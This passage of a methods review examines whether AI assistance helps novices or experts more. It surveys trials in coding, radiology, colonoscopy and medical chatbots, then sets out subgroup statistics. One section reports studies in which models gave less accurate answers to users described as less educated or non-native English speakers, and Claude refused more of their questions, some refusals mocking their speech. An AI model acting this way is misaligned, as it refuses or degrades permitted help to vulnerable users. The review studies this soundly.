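Patent drafting is a problem for this account because juniors gained most, even though the task is complex by most definitions. If they gained most because the drafting was within the AI's abilities, then what matters is the AI's skill at the task, not the task's complexity. An also expects more tasks to become routine as AI improves. Unless researchers rate a task's complexity before they see who gained, the account can fit almost any result.

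### Experts miss the AI's mistakes too

Perhaps novices do worse because only experts notice when the AI is wrong. In that case, novices' performance should drop more than experts' on tasks the AI gets wrong, and the difference should disappear on tasks it gets right.

The most direct test is the consulting case that GPT-4 got wrong. Consultants at every skill level became less accurate, and it isn't clear whether the weaker ones' accuracy fell more. In the Turkish math trial, the chatbot's mistakes don't seem to have been the main problem.

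*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, October 2026) directly examined who notices a mistake. The researchers watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use the same AI coding agent on a data-science assignment that an employer had used in hiring. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The researchers classified 8 as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' ratings of their own data-science experience and confidence.

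The assignment's data did not show which employees had left, as the instructions stated. When told only to do the task, the agent made up the missing information from other columns and then used the same columns to predict it. For example, it might assume that everyone who worked very long hours had left, and then find that long hours predict leaving. Such a model looks almost perfectly accurate but provides no information about who really leaves.

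Fifteen participants got as far as building a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it, although four were experts. The only two participants who recognized or deliberately avoided the problem were expert data scientists.

The researchers also scored how complete and how valid the work was, and asked people to explain what they had built. The novices' work was somewhat more complete. The experts' work was slightly more valid (59% against 50%), though with so few people this could easily be chance. The clearest difference was in understanding, where experts averaged 51% and novices 22%, although three of the eight experts scored zero.

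How people worked seemed to matter as well as how much they knew. Those who did more of the work themselves understood it better (a correlation of 0.73) but finished less of it (−0.59). People who said beforehand that they trusted AI were more confident in their results, but their work was no better. Novices tended to overestimate how involved they would be.

Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses. Everyone used the agent, so the study can't show whether it helped or harmed anyone, and the 30-minute limit penalized careful work. The study still casts doubt on the idea that an expert overseeing an AI will catch its mistakes.

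### People use the same tool differently

Some people ask an AI for explanations and others ask it for answers. If this difference determines how much they benefit, the gap should widen where skilled people ask for explanations more often than novices do, and narrow where they ask for them less often.

Studies of tutoring and coding give some support to the idea that habits of use matter. Developers who asked the assistant about concepts scored higher on the quiz than those who had it write everything, and the version of the Turkish chatbot that gave hints removed the harm. The Turkish result is stronger evidence because the trial was randomized. But it doesn't show that habits explain the differences between novices and experts, and in Kenya the two groups asked similar questions.

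People who are skilled at a task may not be skilled at using AI for it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI's help, and the teams that were best at answering questions were not consistently the best at using the AI. One strong team ignored too much good advice and one weak team accepted too much bad advice, while middling teams balanced these two errors best. The self-study trial by Anand and Idan also suggested that the two skills don't always go together.

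But knowing the subject still helps. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2025) followed 36 graduate students through a data-science course. Students with more technical experience wrote clearer requests and used AI to improve their plans, while novices used it more to fix immediate problems such as errors in their code. Technical experience predicted homework success, but familiarity with AI did not.

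Time also seemed to matter. Experienced students may have had no advantage when they had only about 15 minutes for each task, but they did have one on assignments that allowed far more time. Everyone could use AI on the longer assignments, so the advantage might have been even larger without it. If the pattern holds elsewhere, trials of 20 or 30 minutes could show AI narrowing the gap more than it would in ordinary work.

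### The studies measured different things

Some of the results may conflict only because the studies used different measures. Even within a single study, the pattern often changes when researchers switch from one measure to another. Junior patent lawyers gained most on drafts they wrote with AI, but not on the review they did without it. Turkish students did better in practice but worse on the exam. The best support agents resolved as many issues per hour as before, but a smaller share of their customers' problems. Consultants using GPT-4 wrote memos that were more persuasive but more often wrong.

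This explanation has the best support because in each case the people and the tool stayed the same and only the measure changed. The choice of measure alone can also make a gap look wider or narrower, as with the difference and the ratio in the economic model.

Whether a study measured assisted performance doesn't explain every difference in results. The writing trial and the Kenyan trial both measured it, but weak writers gained and weak businesses lost. Part of the reason may be how performance was judged. Graders judged the writers' text, while customers judged what the business owners did, and advice that reads well can still lose a business money. The need to choose and check the AI's advice seems the best explanation for the rest of the difference. For coding, none of the five explanations clearly accounts for why newer employees seem to gain more in companies while only senior developers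 clearly gain in public code.

### Do better models make novices safer?

A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes for a novice to miss, but people may also check it less. The evidence points both ways.

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly gave 300 professional translators one of 13 AI models or no AI. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut task time by 21.1% for translators who had been slow on a first task without AI, and by 4.9% for those who had been fast. Quality also rose on average. Better models therefore seem to help weaker workers more, at least with speed. However, the comparison between slow and fast translators doesn't cover quality, and the slow ones may have been more careful rather than less skilled.

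In a later trial with a similar design, Merali (2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They worked faster with newer models, but their grades on analysis and writing tasks stayed at about 4.3 out of 7 whichever model they used, even though the best models scored 5 to 6 alone. People improved the weaker models' work but made the best models' work worse. The main results don't separate novices from experts, but they suggest that a better model doesn't automatically lead to better finished work.

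Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a mathematical explanation. A careful user keeps checking a draft until further checking would cost more time than it is likely to save. If the AI makes an error in a share $q$ of its drafts, the share of finished work that still contains one is

$$\min\left(q,\ \frac{\kappa}{c-R}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, $c$ is the time an error costs later if nobody catches it, and $R$ is the time it takes to fix. In Lijo's example these are 5, 600 and 10 minutes, so errors remain in 0.85% of the finished work. Suppose a novice needs 20 minutes to find an error instead of 5. The limit for the novice is then 3.4%. The last column shows a novice who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it really does.

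| Drafts with an error | Errors left by a careful expert | Errors left by a careful novice | Errors left by an overtrusting novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85% | 3.4% | 10% |
| 2% | 0.85% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the expert spends less time checking but leaves just as many errors. The novices' work improves, and the novice who never checks gains the most. On these assumptions, better models make novices safer.

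But the errors that remain may be harder to find. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but finding an error now takes everyone four times as long. Both the expert and the novice would become less reliable, even though the AI had improved. The expert's finished work would contain errors 3.4% of the time, up from 0.85%. Checking would no longer be worth the novice's time, so the novice's error rate would rise from 3.4% to the AI's own 5%.

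People's trust could also grow faster than the AI's accuracy. Lijo tested the effect of too much trust using an AI reviewer instead of people. When the reviewer was told that drafts contained errors at a tenth of the true rate, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

Some evidence suggests that people also check better systems less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes each and randomly varied the quality of their AI recommendations. The recruiters knew how good their AI was. Those with better AI spent less time on each resume and judged candidates less accurately than those with worse AI.

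This result came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who did worse than the inexperienced ones when they used the higher-quality AI. They were more likely to think for themselves, which helped when the AI was poor but hurt when it was perfect. The trial is therefore good evidence that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, but not that novices are most at risk.

All of this concerns work done with the AI. Using even a model that is always right could leave people less able to work alone, as the fractions experiments suggested.

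## Whom to test and what to measure

To choose between these explanations, researchers need trials that can detect harm to novices. Many trials so far could not, because they included hardly any novices or never tested people without the AI.

### Recruit people who are bad at the task

A company's employees are easy to recruit but, like the BCG consultants, they have usually been selected for skill already.

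A random sample of users can also contain too few novices. If 10% of a product's users are novices, a sample of 200 people includes about 20, with 10 using the AI and 10 working without it. Researchers could instead test the skill of a larger pool of people, then recruit 100 novices and 100 experts from it. To estimate the average effect on real users, they would weight the two groups' results by their shares of the user base, 10% and 90%.

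Selection rules can exclude the people most at risk. The board-game experiment in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* excluded skilled players but also required everyone to pass a test of writing instructions for an AI. In the first of its two studies, the researchers dropped 26 of the 165 people who finished because they had never written to the assistant. These rules made sense for a study of conversations, but an evaluation meant to detect harm needs to include people who use AI badly or hardly at all, if they are among the product's likely users.

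### Measure skill on the task itself

Evaluators often use tenure to identify novices because employers already know it. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that tenure poorly predicted who benefits. 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, giving a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 possible findings, such as a fractured rib. Their error was the difference between that probability and the reference value.

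Averaged over all the findings, the AI's effect ranged from cutting one radiologist's error by 1.4 points to raising another's by 1.3. These changes are sizable, because radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. When the researchers sorted the radiologists by how much the AI had helped or hurt them, one half had improved by 0.47 points on average and the other half had got worse by 0.36.

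Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which of those halves a radiologist would fall into, even in combination. The radiologists predicted to gain less gained 0.09 points, and those predicted to gain more gained 0.07.

Seniority may still predict how well people do with AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, found that junior doctors using AI were less accurate than senior doctors using it, after adjusting for the type of scan. But this finding compares only their accuracy with AI, so the junior doctors could still have improved more than the senior ones by using it.

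Yu and colleagues also measured skill directly, using each radiologist's error without AI, but this didn't reliably predict who benefited either. All the participants were trained radiologists, so AI may still affect real beginners differently. A direct test is still a better way to find novices than tenure, because it measures how well people do the task, which tenure only suggests.

### Keep luck out of the skill groups

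A careless analysis of the same data would have shown that the weakest radiologists gained most, again because of regression to the mean. Suppose two radiologists both have a true average error of 10. On one set of X-rays without AI, the first is unlucky and has an error of 12, while the second is lucky and has an error of 8. Both then use an AI that makes no difference, and have an error of 10. The AI appears to have helped a weak radiologist by 2 points and harmed a strong one by 2.

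Yu and colleagues avoided it with split sampling, which means using one set of cases to measure skill and a different set to measure the AI's effect. Let $u$ be a radiologist's true error without AI, $a$ their error with it, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the luck in two separate sets of cases. Covariance (Cov) is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Using the same cases for both measurements gives

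$$\mathrm{Cov}(u+e_1,\; u+e_1-a) = \mathrm{Cov}(u,\; u-a) + \mathrm{Var}(e_1)$$

while using separate cases gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u+e_1,\; u+e_2-a) = \mathrm{Cov}(u,\; u-a)$$

The extra term, $\mathrm{Var}(e_1)$, is the variance of the luck. It is never negative, so it makes weak performers seem to gain more than they did. In the radiologists' data, using the same cases produced a strong false link, in which each extra point of error without AI went with an apparent gain of 0.36 points. With separate cases, there was no clear link.

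A randomized trial solves the problem more simply if each skill group has its own comparison group, as in the Kenya trial, because luck on the first test then affects both groups alike.

That test needs enough questions to separate skill from luck. Before the AI appeared, the board-game experiment measured skill only by a single move, the player's confidence in that move and a self-rating. These measures barely predicted later scores, even among players who never had the AI.

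### Count serious errors separately

Speed and quality need separate scores, as the support agents' results showed. Serious errors need a third score because they may be too rare to affect an average much. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference value, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by about 17 points. The AI was that far off in only 371 judgments, compared with more than 176,000 in which it was within 20 points.

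An evaluation should include enough tasks the AI is known to get wrong, and report the results for those tasks by skill group. This set of tasks would contain more AI errors than normal work does, so researchers should weight the tasks by how often they occur in practice before calculating an overall average.

### Test people again without the AI

The second study in the board-game experiment used Othello, in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. Players with an AI coach finished the first puzzle almost 6 discs (out of 64) ahead of a group without AI. Everyone then played alone on two new puzzles that required similar ideas but different moves, so nobody could repeat the coach's answer. The AI group's lead shrank to 0.25 discs per game, which could easily be due to chance (95% interval from −0.58 to +1.09).

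The scoring scale of the later test also matters, because a coarse score can miss real differences. In the first study, which used Connect Four, the unassisted score could only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. This was part of the reason the researchers switched to counting discs in Othello.

Experts also need the later test. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 physicians who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, the physicians found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

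This was an observational study, so something other than the AI could have caused the decline. For example, 62% of patients in the earlier period were women, compared with 55% in the later one. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remained. The study also didn't report how long physicians spent looking for growths, which can affect how many they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The review found no direct evidence of clinicians losing skill beyond this study.

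News coverage was less cautious. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* presented the study as showing how quickly AI can erode abilities, though it also quoted one of the researchers, Yuichi Mori, as saying more studies are needed.

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 physicians before, during and after a period of using AI. The inexperienced physicians had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which physicians found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

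| Physicians | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's gain with the AI was statistically clear. After its removal, neither group was clearly better or worse than before.

The timing of the tests may explain the different results. The Polish physicians were still using AI for other patients when they did the colonoscopies without it, while the Norwegian physicians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people stop using the AI. An evaluation could test people without the AI both during a period of regular use and some weeks after it ends. The first test is more relevant to someone who normally has the AI but must cope when it fails.

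Neither study compared these physicians with others who never had the AI. In Norway, the inexperienced group's third phase came an average of about 17 months after the first. They might have improved more in that time without the AI, or training with it may have helped them. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better later performance among physicians who had trained with AI, but the study included only six people.

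### Compare believed gains with measured ones

People can feel that an AI is helping when it isn't, as the experienced programmers in METR's study did when AI slowed them down. To find out whether novices misjudge the AI's effect more than experts do, researchers can ask everyone how many points they think the AI added to their score. They can then compare each group's average estimate with the measured effect on that group, though they can't check any one person's estimate.

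Suppose novices and experts both think the AI raised their scores by 10 points, but it actually raised the experts' scores by 10 and lowered the novices' by 12. The experts are right and the novices are off by 22 points, but a satisfaction survey would show both groups equally happy.

People's ratings of their own performance can correlate with their scores even when the group as a whole is overconfident. After the unassisted Othello puzzles, players who had used the AI rated their success at 2.95 out of 7, compared with 2.51 for the others, although the two groups had done about equally well. Within each group, players who rated themselves higher still tended to score higher (correlations of 0.41 and 0.43).

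### Record how people use the tool

Conversation logs can give evaluators clues about why an AI helped some people and not others. One Othello player's first message to the AI coach was "where?!" and the next four were all "now?". This player narrowly won with the AI, finishing with 33 discs, but averaged 24 without it. Another player tried to work out general rules, such as whether to prefer edge squares, and never asked for a move. That player finished with 19 discs with the AI but averaged 36 without it, and said the AI hadn't been helpful.

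The researchers chose these players as extreme cases, but the overall pattern was similar. Players who explained their thinking in more of their messages tended to do better later without AI (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked for the next move more often tended to do worse (−0.22). But players who explain their thinking may simply pay more attention to the board, and might have done better anyway.

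Comparing heavy users with light users has the same weakness. If novices use the AI more than experts do, heavy users will score lower on a later test even if the AI did them no harm. Adjusting for scores on an earlier test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

To find out whether a way of using AI causes harm, researchers have to randomly assign people to assistants that encourage different habits, as in the Turkish math trial. They can still use logs to check whether people used the assistant as intended and whether anyone in the comparison group also used AI.

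### Ask the same question as different users

Trials are slow and expensive, so developers may want to start with cheaper checks. They can send a model the same question from users described in different ways and see whether some users get worse answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 this way. They put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country.

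On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English than when there was no biography. On science questions, the declines were smaller and GPT-4's was not statistically significant. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Some of its refusals mocked the user's way of speaking.

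The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were exaggerated, and few people introduce themselves this way. The models are also old. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tried a similar check on newer, inexpensive models, using notes an assistant might remember about a user. The test had 100 everyday questions whose answers needed to include critical facts. For example, someone with a gasoline generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator in the rain, and needs a warning about carbon monoxide. The table gives the share of answers that left out at least one critical fact.

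| Model | No added note | Three irrelevant notes | User is anxious and "not good with numbers" | User prefers short, simple answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 28% | 38% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 6% | 18% | 23% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 14% | 19% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 7% | 10% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 5% | 12% | 14% |

The irrelevant notes are a control, because any extra text can change an answer. The note about anxiety and numbers clearly caused more omissions than the irrelevant notes did in Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, but not in the other two models. Other AI models wrote the questions and graded the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

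Developers can also vary the wording of a request instead of describing the user. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 models on writing requests at different levels of English. It used a four-point scale for qualities such as content, vocabulary and spelling. Each one-point improvement in a quality was associated with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of five. But requests with weak "content" were also vaguer, so missing information may explain part of the difference.

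The results in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) need similar caution. GPT-4o-mini got about 91% of one set of questions right in Indian English, but the set included only questions it had already answered correctly in standard American English. Any rewording could therefore lower the score but not raise it. A fair comparison would also include questions reworded within standard English.

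These checks can detect when a model gives some users worse answers, but not when people use equally good answers differently. They might have missed the problem with the Kenyan business assistant, which gave similar advice to weak and strong businesses.

### Put the model in front of lay people

A small test with real users can reveal problems that testing the model alone would miss. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten medical scenarios, name the conditions that might be responsible, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search.

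| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People without the chatbots chose the right course of action about as often as those with them, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, roughly the difference between 33% and 46%. They were also more likely to name a serious condition that a doctor would want to rule out.

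The conversations suggest two reasons. People often left out important symptoms, and 16 of 30 sampled conversations began with only part of the necessary information. People also had trouble choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and the conditions people finally listed were hardly better, at 39%. The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

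The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The trial also didn't include doctors, so it can't show whether experts would have done better with the models where lay people did worse. But it did show that a model that does well alone can make lay people worse at part of a task. Testing the models on medical exam questions didn't reveal this problem. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of people using it got the matching scenario right.

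### Simulated novices are a poor substitute

Simulated users would be cheaper still. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, after telling it that it had no medical knowledge. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. It was also too consistent, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

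More importantly, the simulation didn't show where real people would struggle. Real people did only slightly better in scenarios where the simulated patient chose the right course of action more often, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated to the simulated patient's.

Telling a model to act ignorant doesn't remove its knowledge. Cahyono had GPT-6 Luna play a user who read the assistant's answer and then stated a plan. The share of plans that were harmful or uninformed stayed between 20% and 23% in every version of the test, even when the answers left out many critical facts. The model apparently filled the gaps from its own knowledge, which a real novice might not be able to do.

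Simulated users can help developers find obvious faults. But before using them to estimate harm to novices, developers should check that simulated users' results predict those of real novices on the same tasks.

### A checklist for the design

- Define "novice" by a score on a test of the task, and set the cutoff before the trial.
- Recruit enough novices for a separate estimate, including people who are bad at using AI.
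- Assign people at random within each skill group, and report how many drop out of each.
- Include tasks on which the AI is wrong.
- Score speed, quality and serious errors separately, with graders who don't know who used AI.
- Test both novices and experts on new tasks without the AI, alongside a comparison group that never had it.
- Ask people to estimate their gain in the same units as the score.
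- Save the conversations, but don't treat a comparison of heavy and light users as proof of cause.
- Report every outcome by skill group as well as on average.

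## How to test whether one group is harmed

After a randomized trial, researchers have to determine whether the AI system really harmed novices, because a small group can score several points lower by chance.

Suppose the company whose experts gain 10 points and whose novices lose 12 got those estimates by testing 178 experts and 64 novices, with half of each group using the assistant. If scores within each group have an SD of 20, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance adds to an estimate, is 3 for experts and 5 for novices. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from +4 to +16 for experts and from −22 to −2 for novices.

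### One equation for both groups

Researchers usually estimate both effects at once, with a regression that includes an interaction term:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_i + \beta_2 S_i + \beta_3 A_i S_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is a person's score, $A_i$ is 1 if they have the AI and 0 if not, and $S_i$ is 1 for an expert and 0 for a novice. The interaction term is the product $A_i S_i$, which is 1 only for experts with the AI.

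| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in the company's trial |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | Novices' average score without the AI | 40 |
| $\beta_1$ | Effect of the AI on novices | −12 |
| $\beta_2$ | Experts' lead over novices without the AI | 30 |
| $\beta_3$ | Effect on experts minus effect on novices | 22 |

The effect on experts is $\beta_1 + \beta_3$, or 10. The test for harm to novices uses $\beta_1$, and the test for a difference between the two groups uses $\beta_3$. The standard error of $\beta_3$ is $\sqrt{3^2 + 5^2} = 5.8$, so the difference of 22 has an interval of about 11 to 33. But a clear difference doesn't prove harm, because gains of 2 for novices and 24 for experts would also differ by 22.

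It is easy to mistake $\beta_1$ for the average effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses this problem in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), and a reader's comment there describes a study of hospital safety. The coefficient on leadership was about +1 and its interaction with large hospitals about −1, so leadership seemed to matter in small hospitals and make no difference in large ones. According to the reader, the study concluded that leadership mattered everywhere, and more in small hospitals.

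Subtracting the average of $S$ from each person's value avoids the confusion. If 70% of the company's staff are experts, $S$ becomes 0.3 for experts and −0.7 for novices. Then $\beta_1$ is the average effect, +3.4, and $\beta_3$ is still 22.

$S$ can also be the baseline test score, which keeps information that splitting people into two groups discards. If novices start at 40 and experts at 70, the effect rises by about 0.73 points for each point of baseline skill and crosses zero at a score of about 56. This assumes the effect changes linearly with baseline score. If the AI harms only the weakest people, a straight line could put the crossing point in the wrong place, so it is worth checking the result with three or more skill groups. *Bayesian analysis of heterogeneous treatment effects for patient-centered outcomes research* gives the equation for three or more groups, with one interaction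 term for each group after the first.

### "Significant for experts but not for novices"

Many reports don't test whether the effect differs between groups. They find a significant effect in one group and no significant effect in the other, and conclude that the AI works only for the first. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) uses an invented trial of a blood-pressure drug to show why this reasoning is wrong.

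One drug reduced the risk of death by 27% among 760 patients. The reduction was 27% among the 500 patients aged 50 or over, which was statistically significant, and 29% among the 260 younger patients, which was not. The younger group was too small to give a clear result. Someone who looked only at whether each result was significant would conclude that the drug doesn't work for younger people, although their estimated benefit was slightly larger. A direct test of the difference between the groups gives a p-value of 0.89, so there is no sign that the drug's effect depends on age.

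Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this common mistake among the likely reasons so many small studies report differences between groups.

With only 64 novices, the company's trial would also miss a true loss of 8 points about two times in three. In those cases, reporting "no significant harm to novices" would mislead readers about the assistant, even though it accurately describes the test result.

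### What 24 junior lawyers can show

The main result of the patent trial has the same form, a gain for seniors and no average gain for juniors. By Park's count, 17 of the juniors who did the review had used the AI and 7 had not. If the SD of their scores is 1, the standard error of the effect on juniors is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{17} + \frac{1}{7}} = 0.45$$

so the margin of error is about 0.9 SD. If the AI had harmed the juniors' judgment by 0.45 SD, as much as it seemed to help the seniors', a trial of this size would have detected the loss only about one time in six. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 155 juniors. Dividing the same 24 evenly would have reduced the standard error only to 0.41.

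In a simple comparison, seniors gained 0.45 SD more than juniors, with a standard error of about 0.52. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.6 to +1.5, so the comparison doesn't establish Nordqvist's claim that the gains were "concentrated among experienced lawyers".

Showing that the juniors' scores spread out takes even more data. In a standard test for equal spread, the SD among the 17 would have to be about 2.3 times the SD among the 7 to make chance an unlikely explanation.

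### Four times the sample, or sixteen

Trials are usually just large enough to detect an average effect, which is too small for most comparisons between groups. Suppose $N$ people take part, half of them novices and half experts, and half of each group get the AI. If $\sigma$ is the SD within each group, then

$$\text{SE of average effect} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

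$$\text{SE of difference in effects} = \sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The difference between the two groups' effects is calculated from four averages, each based on a quarter of the people, so its standard error is twice that of the average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times the sample needed to detect the average effect, and detecting a difference half as large takes sixteen times.

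| Effect on novices | Effect on experts | Average effect | Difference | Sample needed to detect the difference, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +15 | +25 | +20 | 10 | 16 times |
| +10 | +30 | +20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | +40 | +20 | 40 | The same |
| −20 | +60 | +20 | 80 | A quarter |

A trial needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 SD. It needs about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting a 0.2 SD difference between the effect on novices and the effect on experts, and about 12,500 if that difference is 0.1 SD.

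The first three rows are Gelman's examples. He treats a difference half as large as the average effect as a useful starting point, but says the right figure depends on the case. The last row adds a crossover, where the two groups have effects of opposite sign. A crossover is easier to detect because, with groups of equal size, the difference between them is always more than twice the average effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* therefore bases its sample sizes partly on whether an effect reverses in one group or only gets weaker.

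Showing that novices lose still requires enough novices in the sample. In the last row, detecting their loss of 20 takes twice the sample needed to detect the average gain of 20, because only half the people are novices. The required sample grows if novices are rarer. When a share $p$ of the sample are novices, detecting a difference between the two groups' effects as large as the average effect takes $1/(p(1-p))$ times the sample needed to detect the average effect, which is 4 times when half are novices and about 11 times when a tenth are.

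Small trials also exaggerate the differences they find. In his 2018 post of the same title, Gelman considers a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, where the true difference between groups is half as large as that effect. The trial has only a 10% chance of finding the difference significant, and when it does, the estimate is on average more than three times too large, because only overestimates are large enough to reach significance. A surprising subgroup result from a modest trial is therefore probably too large, even if it has the right sign.

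### A test for effects of opposite sign

The statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test in 1985 for the pattern they called crossover. It starts from the assumption that there is no crossover, meaning that no group loses or no group gains. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics program, gives the steps. Divide each group's effect $d_h$ by its standard error $s_h$ and square the result. Add up the squares for the groups that gained, add up the squares for the groups that lost, and take the smaller total:

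$$Q = \min\left(\sum_{d_h > 0} \left(\frac{d_h}{s_h}\right)^2,\ \sum_{d_h < 0} \left(\frac{d_h}{s_h}\right)^2\right)$$

For the company, the experts contribute (10/3)² = 11.1 and the novices contribute (−12/5)² = 5.76, so $Q$ is the smaller total, 5.76. The 5% threshold for two groups is 2.71, so this is good evidence of a crossover (p = 0.008). Because $Q$ is the smaller total, very strong evidence of a gain can't make up for weak evidence of a loss. The Kenyan split also exceeds the threshold, with a $Q$ of about 3.5 based on the working paper's intervals.

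The threshold rises with the number of groups and is 6.50 for five. If the company had used five skill groups and found the same loss of 12 in only one of them, with the same standard error, the result would not be significant. Researchers should therefore choose the number of groups before they see the results.

With many groups, the test misses most crossovers. In *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996) considered a medical trial in ten centers that was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the average benefit. If patients in two centers lost as much as the average patient gained, the test would detect the crossover at most 35% of the time. In one of their simulations, the average benefit was significant in 94% of trials and the differences between groups were significant in 77%, but the crossover test was significant in only 4%.

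Boos and colleagues worry that researchers will take such a result to mean that the differences don't matter. They suggest also reporting the SD of the groups' true effects, estimated by removing the spread due to chance, as a ratio to the average effect. If this ratio is 1 and the effects follow a bell curve, about 16% of groups are worse off. They suggest investigating when the ratio is clearly above 0.5. The ratio is most useful for a product with many kinds of users, such as an assistant that a company gives to 20 departments.

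If the only question is whether novices lose, the crossover test is unnecessary, because the interval for novices is enough.

### Searching for groups nobody thought of

Something other than baseline skill may separate the people who gain from the people who lose. With enough data, researchers can use an algorithm to search for it among age, job, language, past use of AI and anything else they recorded before the trial.

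A causal forest is one way to do this. It consists of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits people into two groups, such as those who scored above and below 45 on the baseline test. At each step, the algorithm picks the split that makes the AI's estimated effect differ most between the two groups. Within each final group, it estimates the effect by subtracting the average score of people without the AI from that of people with it. A single tree is unreliable, so the algorithm builds thousands of them on random parts of the data and averages their results. In the usual version, it uses half of each tree's data to choose the groups and the other half to estimate the effects.

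The result is a predicted effect for each person. It is still an average over people with similar characteristics.

Sorted group effects are a simpler way to check whether such predictions are any good:

1. Divide the participants at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to train a model that predicts the AI's effect from baseline characteristics.
3. Apply the model to the second half, and sort those people into, say, five groups from the lowest predicted effect to the highest.
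4. Within each group, compare people who had the AI with people who didn't.
5. Check how the lowest group differs from the highest in skill, age and so on.

If the group with the lowest predictions loses in step 4, that is evidence that the model can identify who is harmed. Researchers usually repeat the procedure with many random divisions and report the median, because a single division can produce a misleading result by chance. Using this kind of sorting, researchers found a group of Kenyan businesses that lost, but they found no difference among the radiologists.

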